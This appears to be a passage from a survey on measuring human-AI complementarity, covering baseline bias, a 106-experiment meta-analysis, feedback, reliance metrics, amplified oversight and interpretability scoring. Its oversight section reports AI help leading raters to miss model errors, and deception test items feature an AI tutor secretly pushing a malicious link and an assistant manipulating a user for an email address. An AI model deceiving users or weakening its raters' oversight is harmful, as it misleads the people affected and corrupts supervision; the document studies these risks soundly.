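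The bias shrinks quickly as the gap between the true scores grows, and is less than 0.2 points when the gap is 6 points. It also shrinks if the researcher measures the AI more precisely, which is usually easy. If the AI's score in the example were exact, the bias would be 1.2 points.

A simple way to avoid the problem is to compare the team with each member separately. The researcher calculates one confidence interval for team minus human and another for team minus AI, and claims complementarity only if both intervals lie above zero. The researcher can also choose the baseline from pilot data and keep it whatever the main study finds.

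Reporting only the best of several team designs creates the opposite bias, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good.

### Average gains and individual gains

A group can show a positive complementarity effect even if no one in it scores higher with the AI than both they and the AI score alone. Suppose the AI scores 60 alone, Ann scores 40 alone and Ben scores 80 alone. With the AI, Ann copies its answers and scores 60, which only matches the AI's score, while Ben ignores it and scores 80, which only matches his own score alone. The human average and the AI's score are both 60, but the team average is 70, so the group shows a complementarity effect of +10.

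This may still be a good result for an employer, who gets better work on average. But if the employer could identify people like Ben in advance, it could get equally good work by having Ben work alone and replacing Ann with the AI.

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of gain in a classroom experiment with 69 participants. Each participant played up to three rounds of a game about how much stock to order, with a different product in each round. In one round, they saw the recommendation of a traditional ordering algorithm. In another, they also saw a language model's recommendation and its reasons. In a third, the model placed the orders and the participant could give it guidance every four periods. The order of products and the kind of help were matched at random.

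In this study, "human alone" means a person using the traditional algorithm, which is common practice in the industry. Whether the same people and model gained from working together depended on who made the final decision. Participants who saw the model's recommendation and made the final decision had an average profit score of 0.5338, compared with 0.4842 for the better baseline. The complementarity effect was 0.0496, about 10% of the baseline, and is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). When the model placed the orders with human guidance, the average score was 0.464, below the model's score of 0.482 on its own.

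To study individuals, Baek and colleagues gave each person their own baseline, the higher of that person's solo score and the AI's. Averaged over people, the individual effect was 0.048 for the first product (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.091), −0.012 for the second (−0.037 to 0.009) and 0.022 for the third (−0.034 to 0.074). The mean of the three is about 0.019, well under half of the group effect. Much of the group effect therefore resembles the case of Ann and Ben, though noise may explain some of the difference between the group and individual effects. A person's score in a single game is partly luck, and taking the higher of that score and the AI's raises the individual baseline for the reason given above.

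Nobody played the same product both with and without the model, so the experiment can't show which people gained. It can give a minimum share. Suppose that 70% of people have an individual baseline of 0.50 or less, but only 30% score 0.50 or less when working with the AI. Then at least 40% of people must have moved from below 0.50 to above it. The general rule is

share who gain ≥ the largest value of F_a(t) − F_b(t) over all scores t,

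where F_a(t) is the share of people whose individual baseline is at most t, and F_b(t) is the share whose score with the AI is at most t. This gave minimum shares of 60.5%, 30.2% and 35.9% for the three products.

The confidence intervals for these shares all exclude zero. Baek and colleagues stress this, but it is weak evidence because the largest gap between two noisy curves is nearly always positive, even if nobody gained. With about 21 people in each group, as in this study, two groups drawn from the same smooth distribution would show a largest gap of about 17 points on average. The 60.5% is far above that, so it is good evidence that many people gained on the first product. The other two figures are much less certain.

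### The meta-analysis of 106 experiments

A single experiment can't show how often complementarity occurs, so Vaccaro and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the team. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these reported 370 effects from 106 experiments.

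Because the experiments used different scores, the researchers converted each effect to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores between participants. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift, all experiments | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Complementarity, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
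| Complementarity, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Complementarity, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Complementarity, human better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Complementarity, AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI helped people considerably, but human-AI teams did worse than their better member alone. An uplift of 0.64 means that, if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. The baseline in each experiment was the higher of the two solo scores, so the complementarity figure includes the bias that arises when those scores are close. With 50 people per group and an exact score for the AI, that bias would be at most about 0.06, which is too small to explain the result.

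#### Which tasks and which member was better

Participants chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as text or an image, in creation tasks. The difference between the two task types was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the gain on creation tasks was not, since its confidence interval includes zero. Only 34 of the effects came from creation tasks. MIT Sloan's (2024) press release on the study said that teams "showed much potential" in creative work. The result is a fair reason for more research, but it doesn't establish that teams already do better on such work.

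Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide more naturally than decision tasks, with the person contributing ideas and the AI doing routine work. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI beforehand. Their average complementarity was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps.

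Whether people or the AI were better alone has a larger effect. The researchers explain this by suggesting that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That fits the results for birds and hotel reviews, but part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Someone who ignores the AI has a complementarity effect of zero if people are better than the AI, but a negative one if the AI is better. On the hotel reviews, ignoring the AI would give 55 − 73 = −18 points. People could therefore be equally good at judging advice in both situations and still show losses in only one. Ignoring the AI can't explain the positive effect of 0.46 where people were better, since it would have produced zero.

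Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference on average, but the experiments were very different, so some explanations may still help.

#### Limits of the meta-analysis

The complementarity effects varied widely, and by one standard measure, 97.7% of that variation was not due to sampling error. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular team.

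*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the systems were classifiers, which sort items into categories, and that they predate frontier language models. About 85% of the effects came from decision tasks, many on researchers' own platforms, so the sample reflects what was convenient to study more than how people use AI at work. The requirement for three scores also excluded tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, where a team might help most.

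Researchers and journals tend to publish mainly positive results. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of this publication bias for uplift but not for complementarity, so the average uplift of 0.64 may be too high. They did not correct for the bias because common corrections can overshoot.

### Whether feedback changes the result

People can hardly learn when to trust an AI if nobody tells them which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that the meta-analysis is too pessimistic because most of its studies gave no such feedback. They reviewed all 74 papers and recorded whether participants had any chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were correct. Only 10 papers included conditions with feedback,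 and these contributed 98 of the 370 effects.

| Conditions | Complementarity without feedback | Complementarity with feedback | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

The figures are again Hedges' g, and the ranges are credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. The differences come from the statistical model, so they may not equal one column minus the other. Feedback made no clear difference in conditions without explanations.

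These results do not overturn the meta-analysis. Even with both feedback and explanations, the interval for complementarity includes zero, and that estimate comes from only 24 effects. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways, and Berger and colleagues call their results correlational. They reran the analysis with each of the original study characteristics added in turn, and the direction stayed the same in all 12 versions. Those characteristics are therefore unlikely explanations, but the reruns can't rule out others, especially with only ten papers.

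Learning to trust the AI also differs from learning to improve on it. In three studies with data on individual trials, participants learned to agree with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. If the AI outperforms the person, perfect agreement with it raises the complementarity effect only to zero. To get above zero, people must recognise when the AI is wrong.

The re-analysis narrows the scope of the original result, because the −0.23 mostly describes people who had just started working with an AI and never found out whether it was right. These conditions resemble work such as screening job applicants, where nobody learns how the rejected candidates would have done, more than jobs where people learn the outcome within hours. A proper test would randomize whether people get feedback, both among those working with the AI and among those working alone, because feedback also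 teaches people the task itself. It would then compare scores on the last trials.

### Results with recent models

Two 2026 studies by overlapping groups of researchers tested newer models on tasks chosen to leave people something to contribute. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 crowd workers on questions about facts, long texts, specialist knowledge and deception. The model scored 68.9%, while the crowd workers' majority answer scored 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect choice between the two answers would score about 78%. Choosing based on each side's confidence scored 69.3%, a complementarity effect of 0.4 percentage points out of a possible 8.9.

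Both studies also gave people help before they answered. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. Shi and colleagues showed people three possible answers from Sonnet, or had Google's Gemini divide the question into smaller parts and fill in the ones it was confident about.

| Kind of help | Human | AI | Team | Uplift | Complementarity effect |
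|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers from GPT-5-mini | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% | +9.9 | +0.6 |
| Three answers from Sonnet | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% | −0.8 | −3.6 |
| Smaller parts from Gemini | 62.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% | +2.0 | +1.1 |

Neither positive complementarity effect is good evidence of real complementarity. The first is 0.6 points on 122 test questions, which is less than one question. The second comes from the study by Shi and colleagues, which did not randomise the comparison between people with and without help. The benchmarked models in that study could also search the web on some factual questions, while the assistants could not.

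Combining finished answers did no better. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets and confidence measures, and for each one they used the selection rule that did best on the test data. This should bias the result upward, but the average complementarity effect was still −0.3 points.

The participants in both studies were crowd workers, and experts might have corrected more of the models' errors. The inventory experiment, which also used a language model, found clear complementarity. *CentaurEval* also found it, but on tasks chosen because AI fails at them. Complementarity is therefore still possible with newer models, but it isn't the normal result of giving someone an AI.

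### Whether complementarity is the right target

The main argument for complementarity as a goal is that if a team doesn't outperform its better member, using that member alone would be less trouble. This argument rests on three assumptions, each of which can be false: that either member is available to work alone, that the score covers everything that matters, and that teamwork takes no extra time, effort or money.

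The AI alone isn't an option if the law requires a doctor or judge to make the decision, or if an organisation needs a person who can answer for the result. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that uplift is a suitable measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. The complementarity effect can still be useful there, because it measures the accuracy lost by requiring a human. On the hotel reviews, a legally required human reviewer would lower accuracy by 4 points, a loss that better training might reduce.

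Average accuracy can also hide the reason for having a person involved. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the published correspondence about the meta-analysis, one referee argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved because of rare, severe errors, and that average scores don't reflect this benefit.

An invented example with 1,000 cases shows how much this can matter. Suppose a severe error is 100 times as bad as an ordinary one.

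| | All errors | Severe errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 2 | 298 |
| AI | 50 | 5 | 545 |
| Team | 60 | 1 | 159 |

The AI is the better member when performance is measured by accuracy, and the complementarity effect is −1 point. When it is measured by cost, the human is the better member and the team saves another 139 units. In their reply, the authors recommended composite measures that include the expected cost of different errors. This answers the objection in principle but is hard to do. An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases will most likely not occur in a study of 300, so researchers have to include such cases deliberately and then weight them by how often they really happen.

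Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, add further criticisms. Complementarity has little theory behind it. Researchers can calculate it only afterwards, once they know the right answers, so it can't tell a doctor whether to trust the AI about the next patient. It is also purely relative. Two poor members can form a complementary team that is still poor, and a gain on average can hide a loss for some group of patients. Finally, a yes-or-no verdict ignores how large the gain is and what it costs. To include cost, they define

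net gain = complementarity effect − λ × cost,

where λ is the smallest improvement that an institution demands for each unit of cost. Suppose that the bird team needs one extra minute per image and the institution demands 2 points of accuracy per minute. The net gain is 9 − 2 × 1 = 7 points. If the team needed five extra minutes, it would be −1, and the better member should work alone. The value of λ is a judgement about priorities, so institutions should state it and explain it.

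The formula subtracts the cost of working together from the team's score, but it doesn't subtract the cost of working alone from the person's or the model's score. A buyer needs to know those costs too, because a person's time usually costs far more than a model's. A fuller comparison would subtract from each of the three scores the cost of producing it.

Ferrario and colleagues illustrate the extra work complementarity can require with an imagined forensic laboratory that compares voice recordings. The examiner and the software are both accurate and usually agree, so combining them adds little. Every extra check takes the examiner's time and needs documentation that will hold up in court, which delays other cases. They conclude that such a laboratory should welcome complementarity when it takes little extra work but shouldn't aim for it.

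#### When models outperform people

As models improve, the possible gain shrinks, because the complementarity effect can't be larger than the better member's error rate. Xu and colleagues left one set of factual questions out of their analysis of combined answers because GPT-5-mini already scored 98.3% on it, so no team could have gained more than 1.7 points. The referee expected that teams would rarely beat the AI's average score in future, but didn't think this meant the end of collaboration, and the authors agreed.

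Small gains can still matter at that level, since an improvement from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors. It is therefore useful to report the share of the better member's errors that the team removes. In the bird example, this is (19 − 10)/19, or 47%.

A person's contribution also has to be compared with that of a second model, which is cheaper. In the study by Shi and colleagues, errors correlated at 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and at 0.41 between people and models. On the test questions, the ceiling was 74.9% for the two models together and 78.1% to 79.1% for either model paired with people. People could therefore add more than a second model could, but none of the tested methods consistently turned that potential into better answers.

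#### Complementarity as evidence

Ferrario and colleagues criticise complementarity but want to keep the concept. They start from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. A patient can't check a diagnosis a doctor made with an AI, but can ask whether that way of working has been reliable. Past complementarity is one piece of evidence for its reliability, along with testing on suitable cases, staff training and monitoring after updates.

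On this view, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If an AI never made a mistake, no team could beat it, but a doctor who always followed it would be perfectly reliable. A complementarity effect measured last year is also weak evidence about an updated system, because the new version may make different errors and people may check less carefully as they get used to the AI.

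They advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because developers would then optimise for a relative score instead of a reliable process. When the AI is the better member of the team, developers can easily raise that score by making the AI worse, which lowers the baseline. The complementarity effect can then rise even as the team's accuracy falls, and a regulator who saw only the difference, rather than all three scores, would not notice.

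## Finding out why a team gains or loses

A complementarity effect of zero can have several causes. People may have accepted bad advice or rejected good advice, and training might help them judge it better. Or they may have failed on the same cases as the AI, so that they had nothing to add however well they judged its advice. A researcher can't tell which of these happened from the scores for human alone, AI alone and team, and has to check, for each decision, whether the AI was right and whether the person followed its advice.

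### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Suppose that people make 200 yes-or-no decisions about whether loan applicants will repay, with advice from an AI, and that the results look like this (the counts are invented):

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person followed the advice | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Person rejected the advice | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accepted, which is 40/60 = 67%. Under-reliance is the share of right advice that they rejected, which is 20/140 = 14%. With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. The team was therefore right in the 120 cases where people accepted right advice and the 20 where they rejected wrong advice, which is 140 of 200, or 70%. With more than two answers, a person can reject wrong advice and still be wrong, so the researcher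 also has to record whether each final answer was right.

Some people would have made the same mistake as the AI without any advice, and the table can't show how many, so these rates may overstate how often people relied too much on the AI.

### Asking for an answer before showing the advice

Now suppose that each person answered once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. The same 200 decisions might divide as follows:

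| First answer | Advice | Decisions | Final answer followed the AI | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 30 | 0 |

People alone were right 130 times (65%) and the AI 140 times (70%), so the team's uplift was 5 points and its complementarity effect was zero. People accepted wrong advice 40 times, but in 30 of those cases they had already been wrong by themselves. Wrong advice therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one only 10 times, whereas people failed to use correct advice to fix their own mistakes 20 times.

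*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two measures by Schemmer and colleagues that use people's first answers. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI is right, here 20/40 = 50%. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a right first answer when the AI is wrong, here 20/30 = 67%. By these measures, people were better at resisting bad advice than at accepting good advice, the opposite of what the simpler rates suggest.

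Asking people for a first answer also changes what they do. They may think harder about the case, or defend an answer because they have committed to it. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants judged whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's recommendation immediately and others answered first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data and found that people who answered first followed the AI about as often as they should have, or at least came closer to doing so. But they were slightly worse at choosing which cases to follow it on.

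A study that collects first answers measures how well people do when they have to answer before seeing the AI's advice. If the real product shows its advice immediately, the researcher can randomly assign another group to see it that way and compare the groups' final scores. Alternatively, the researcher can collect unaided answers to the same questions from other people. The assisted group then doesn't have to answer first, but the researcher can't tell what a particular person in it would have answered without the advice.

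### Agreement and trust

The agreement rate is how often the final answer matches the AI's, which is 160/200 = 80% in the example. It is easy to collect, but it is a poor measure of how well people use advice. With the same agreement rate, the team would have scored 90% if all 40 rejected pieces of advice had been wrong, and 50% if all 40 had been right. In 130 of the 160 matches, the person's answer already matched the AI's before they saw the advice.

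Guo and colleagues therefore count only the cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. In the example, people switched to the AI's answer in 30 of 70 disagreements, or 43%. This excludes coincidental matches, but 43% could still be too high or too low.

Trust questionnaires have a similar problem because they measure one general attitude, whereas appropriate reliance depends on which advice a person accepts. Someone can also distrust an AI but follow its advice because checking it takes too long. More trust is an improvement only if people had underestimated the AI.

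Sometimes agreement and accuracy rise together. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, people who received more information from the AI accepted its advice more often and scored higher. Guo and colleagues found that the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have beaten their performance in every condition, so almost anything that increased acceptance was bound to help. We can't conclude from this result that raising acceptance would help people who are about as good as their AI.

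### Comparing people with the best use of the same information

Over-reliance and under-reliance also depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. But if advice is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of case, following it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice. The ideal decision-maker knows how often the person and the AI are each right on similar cases, and always chooses the answer more likely to be right.

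In the loan example, suppose 40 of the 70 disagreements concern applicants with regular salaries, and the AI is right on 32 of these and the person on 8. The other 30 concern applicants with irregular incomes, and the AI is right on 8 of these and the person on 22. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on regular salaries and the person on irregular incomes. That gives 32 + 22 = 54 right answers, plus the 100 that both the AI and the person got right, for a score of 154/200 = 77%.

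The real team scored 70%. To explain the 7-point gap, Guo and colleagues calculate a further score for an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did, which here is in 30 of the 70 disagreements. This decision-maker does best by following the AI on 30 of the regular salaries, which gives 24 right answers on average. Keeping the person's answer on the rest gives another 2 from the remaining 10 regular salaries and 22 from the irregular incomes. With the 100 cases that both the person and the AI got right, the total is 148 out of 200, or 74%.

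The gap then has two parts, which Guo and colleagues express as shares of the largest possible gain over the better member:

reliance loss = (77 − 74) / (77 − 70) = 43%

discrimination loss = (74 − 70) / (77 − 70) = 57%

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. The ideal decision-maker followed the AI in 40 of the 70 disagreements, but the real people followed it in only 30. They therefore relied on it too little overall, even though they accepted 67% of its wrong advice. Telling them how accurate the AI is might reduce the reliance loss, but they would have to learn that it is weak on irregular incomes to reduce the discrimination loss.

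#### Explanations that make people agree

This distinction changes how to interpret an influential experiment on explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people solved tasks from three datasets with an AI about as accurate as they were. Teams scored higher than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right.

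Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations caused over-reliance in their experiment, and Guo and colleagues reanalysed the part that used questions from the American law school admission test. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have done little good. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations that show where the AI is likely to fail, instead of only describing how it reached its answer.

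#### Limits of the benchmark

The ideal score is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written documents. If the researcher treats each case as its own category, the ideal decision-maker effectively knows the answers in advance. In the loan example, its score would rise from 77% to 85%, the highest possible when choosing between the two answers. Guo and colleagues used this generous estimate for their main results, then checked their conclusions with a more conservative one that groups similar cases. Anyone using the method should report both, because the generous estimate can include patterns that nobody could have seen among those people missed.

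The two losses are also not independent. Someone who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss, because they never decide which cases to follow it on. So a lower discrimination loss is good evidence of better judgement only if people followed the AI about equally often in both conditions. The method also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, so it doesn't suit tasks such as estimating a price, where people can settle on a number in between.

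### What each party knows that the other doesn't

Even an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from a second opinion that contains no new information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure how much new information could improve someone's decisions:

value of V = R(D and V) − R(D)

D stands for the decisions that the person or AI already makes, and V for the new information, which can be the other party's answers. R is the best average score that anyone could reach using only the information in the brackets. A value near zero for V means that V is irrelevant or that the decision-maker already uses it.

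In the loan example, suppose that the people and the AI are each wrong equally often on yes and no answers. The best score from the people's first answers is 65%, and adding the AI's answers raises it by 5 points to 70%. Adding the people's answers to the AI's gains nothing, because the best rule using only the two sets of answers is to follow the AI every time. The people's answers become valuable once the rule also uses the applicant's type of income, which raises the best score to 77%. A researcher who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that people had nothing to contribute.

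With real data, the researcher trains one statistical model to predict the truth from D and another to predict it from D and V, then compares the decisions based on each model's predictions. The researcher needs to test the models on cases they were not trained on, because otherwise chance patterns will look like valuable information.

The framework can also estimate the value of information on a single case. Guo and colleagues used this to extend SHAP, a common method that shows how much each feature of a case contributed to a prediction. Their version highlights the features through which the AI adds information missing from people's own decisions. In an online experiment, showing it alongside ordinary SHAP reduced people's errors more than showing ordinary SHAP alone. People also benefited more from an AI that had more of the information they lacked. Both improvements were measured against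 people working alone, so they are evidence of greater uplift but not of complementarity.

### Why confidence did not find the useful human answers

Combining finished answers avoids people misjudging advice, but someone still has to decide whose answer to use. Xu and colleagues tested on 952 questions whether confidence could guide that decision. GPT-5-mini answered every question 20 times and stated its confidence. The researchers used separate questions to fit rules such as taking the human answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold.

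The best hybrid scored 69.3% and the AI alone scored 68.9%, a difference of about four questions. The researchers estimated that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small. The hybrids also used the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of the questions, so their scores could hardly have differed much from the AI's.

People got 8.9% of the questions right that the AI got wrong, so perfect routing would have scored 77.8%. That score is hard to approach because people were right on only 29% (8.9/31.1) of the questions the AI got wrong, which made up 31.1% of the total, and were wrong on about 40% of the questions it got right. If those rates hold in any group of questions, giving the group to people raises the score only if the AI is wrong on more than about 59% of it. The AI was wrong on 62% of the 122 test questions where it was least confident. Even on these, the majority answer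 of people working alone scored 35.2%, compared with 37.7% for the AI, because many of the questions were hard for people too.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Their measure equals 0.5 when confidence is no better than chance at telling the two apart, and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. It was about 0.81 on the wider set of 191 low-confidence questions, but about 0.5 on the deception questions. Rescaling the confidence scores can't fix a value of 0.5, because the scores contain no information about which answers are wrong.

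The content of a question might be a better guide to whether to use the person's answer or the AI's. In one set of conversations, people noticed manipulation, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. These patterns come from small numbers of questions. Shi and colleagues later tried routing questions by content. Compared with using one confidence measure, this corrected more of the AI's mistakes with human answers, but it also overrode more of the AI's right answers.

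### What the two suggested answers changed

When Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the low-confidence questions, with short explanations, individual accuracy rose by 9.9 points. Splitting the questions by whether the AI's own answer was right shows where the gain came from:

| AI's own answer | Questions | People alone | People with two suggestions | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
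|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 (5.8 to 29.0) |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 (−2.2 to 12.7) |

About two thirds of the overall gain came from questions the AI could already answer. Those gains make people more accurate, but they can't make a team more accurate than the AI alone. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

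Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the suggestions caused over-reliance. The adoption rates fit that interpretation, but the accuracy figures are weaker evidence for it. People did not become less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, and the difference between the two changes is about 12 points, with a rough confidence interval from −2 to 26. When the AI was wrong, people who adopted a suggestion were still right 22% of the time, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct.

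Dividing questions into smaller parts failed in a different way. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, and none of them asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This method got all 17 deception questions in the test wrong. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown that the subtasks left out the question people were supposed to answer.

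### People who supervise AI systems

These errors matter especially when people check the work of an AI. Developers use human ratings to train models and to look for harmful behaviour. If an AI assistant leads raters to accept a model's mistakes, training can reward those mistakes despite human review. Researchers at Google DeepMind use the term "amplified oversight" for using AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that outperform their human supervisors.

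*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI raters at checking the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater with a search engine was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority answer of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Using the human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

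The confidence threshold worked here because people stayed fairly accurate on sentences that were hard for the AI. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the reported 1.6 points may be slightly too high. Several nearby thresholds also gave a gain, so the improvement is unlikely to be pure luck.

Jain and colleagues then tried ten forms of assistance on the 280 sentences. Showing the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made people rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong, and raised the hybrid's accuracy to 91.3%. The benefit disappeared as raters gained experience, and the forms that pushed people towards an answer became harmful. A company that tests an assistant on new raters therefore needs to test it again once they are experienced.

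The October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues found a similar danger on a wider range of safety tasks. The researchers hid the model's confidence and shuffled its three suggestions to discourage people from simply accepting its favourite, but people with suggestions still corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors than people without them. With Gemini's subtasks, people corrected 21.8% of Gemini's errors, down from 36.2%. The overall scores hid most of this damage because accuracy on questions the models got right rose by 7.3 points with suggestions and 11.5 with subtasks. Some errors matter more than others to a safety team. Raters recognised 89.7% of one set of unsafe plans without help, but 81.2% with suggestions and 84.9% with subtasks.

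The assignment to these conditions may not have been random, so the assistance may not have caused the whole difference. Shi and colleagues also describe two mistakes that nearly misled them. On one dataset, they had about seven unaided answers per question but three assisted ones. The majority of a larger group is usually more accurate, so assistance looked harmful. On another, their software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers for formatting reasons but almost none from people working with subtasks, which made the subtasks look better than they were. Researchers who compare majority answers should use the same number of raters in every condition and check how many answers they lose from each.

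Shi and colleagues also acknowledge failings in how they protected participants. Some tasks involved deception and potentially harmful actions, but the study had no ethics review. Its materials included no explicit consent procedure, content warnings, privacy notice or information about withdrawing. The researchers stored participants' IDs from the recruitment site with their ratings, though they did not publish the ratings. They could have included a consent procedure, since Xu and colleagues obtained informed consent from people recruited through the same site for similar tasks.

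## Measuring interpretability by what people can do with it

An explanation that suits one person can be useless to another, so the evaluator has to decide who needs to understand the model and what they will do with that understanding. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that no single explanation can serve a regulator, a physician and a developer. The regulator may want to know whether race or sex unduly affects a hiring model's decisions. The physician may want to check that a clinical model doesn't rely on features with no biological relevance. The developer may only want a list of the features the model uses, so that she can drop the others.

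*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studies interpretability by varying factors that may influence it, such as the number of variables in a model, and measuring what people can then do. The available tests range from scores that need no participants to decisions on the real task, and they subdivide Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels.

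| Test | What the participant does | What the researcher learns |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores | Nothing | Whether the explanation has some formal feature |
| Ratings of clarity | Reads the explanation and gives an opinion | Whether people think they understand |
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output for an input | Whether people can anticipate the model |
| Altered inputs | Sees one output explained, then predicts the output for a changed input | Whether the explanation carries over to other cases |
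| Catching errors | Judges whether the model has gone wrong | Whether people notice mistakes, and how often they raise false alarms |
| Deciding better | Makes their own decision with the model's help | Whether the explanation improves the result |

### Automatic scores

The simplest automatic score is sparsity, or how few variables a model uses. A model with fewer variables gives people less to read, but they can still misread it.

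Researchers who study the inside of language models have far more to describe. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. One feature might be active mainly in text about dogs, for example. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the standard way to label and score these features. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. Another language model then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the formula for the score is

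score = correct predictions ÷ all predictions.

A high score can be easy to get. If a feature is active in one of 15 texts, a model that always predicts "inactive" is right 14 times, or 93%. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, point out that low scores are also hard to interpret, because the score depends on the quality of both the description and the feature. A bad description can therefore make an understandable feature look obscure. They propose scores that need no written description, and compare them with human evaluations.

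Other teams have checked the automatic scores against people's judgements. *C²R* (2026), which introduces a way of training sparse autoencoders, reports that GPT-5-mini agreed with human annotators 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no judgements, about 5% of the answers must have been "active". A judge that always answered "inactive" would then have agreed with people about 95% of the time, so the correlation is more informative.

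In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated how plausible the interpretations of 40 features were, without knowing the automatic scores. One researcher's pass-or-fail verdicts matched the automatic ones on 38 features, and the other's on 37. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) compared GPT-4o's scores with people's on 100 features, and most differed by less than 2 points. Agreement within 2 points is loose for a study in which one method's average score fell by only about 0.3 points as its settings changed. Averaging over many features cancels random disagreements, but it can't remove a tendency to score one method's features too generously. The paper calls the results indicative rather than definitive.

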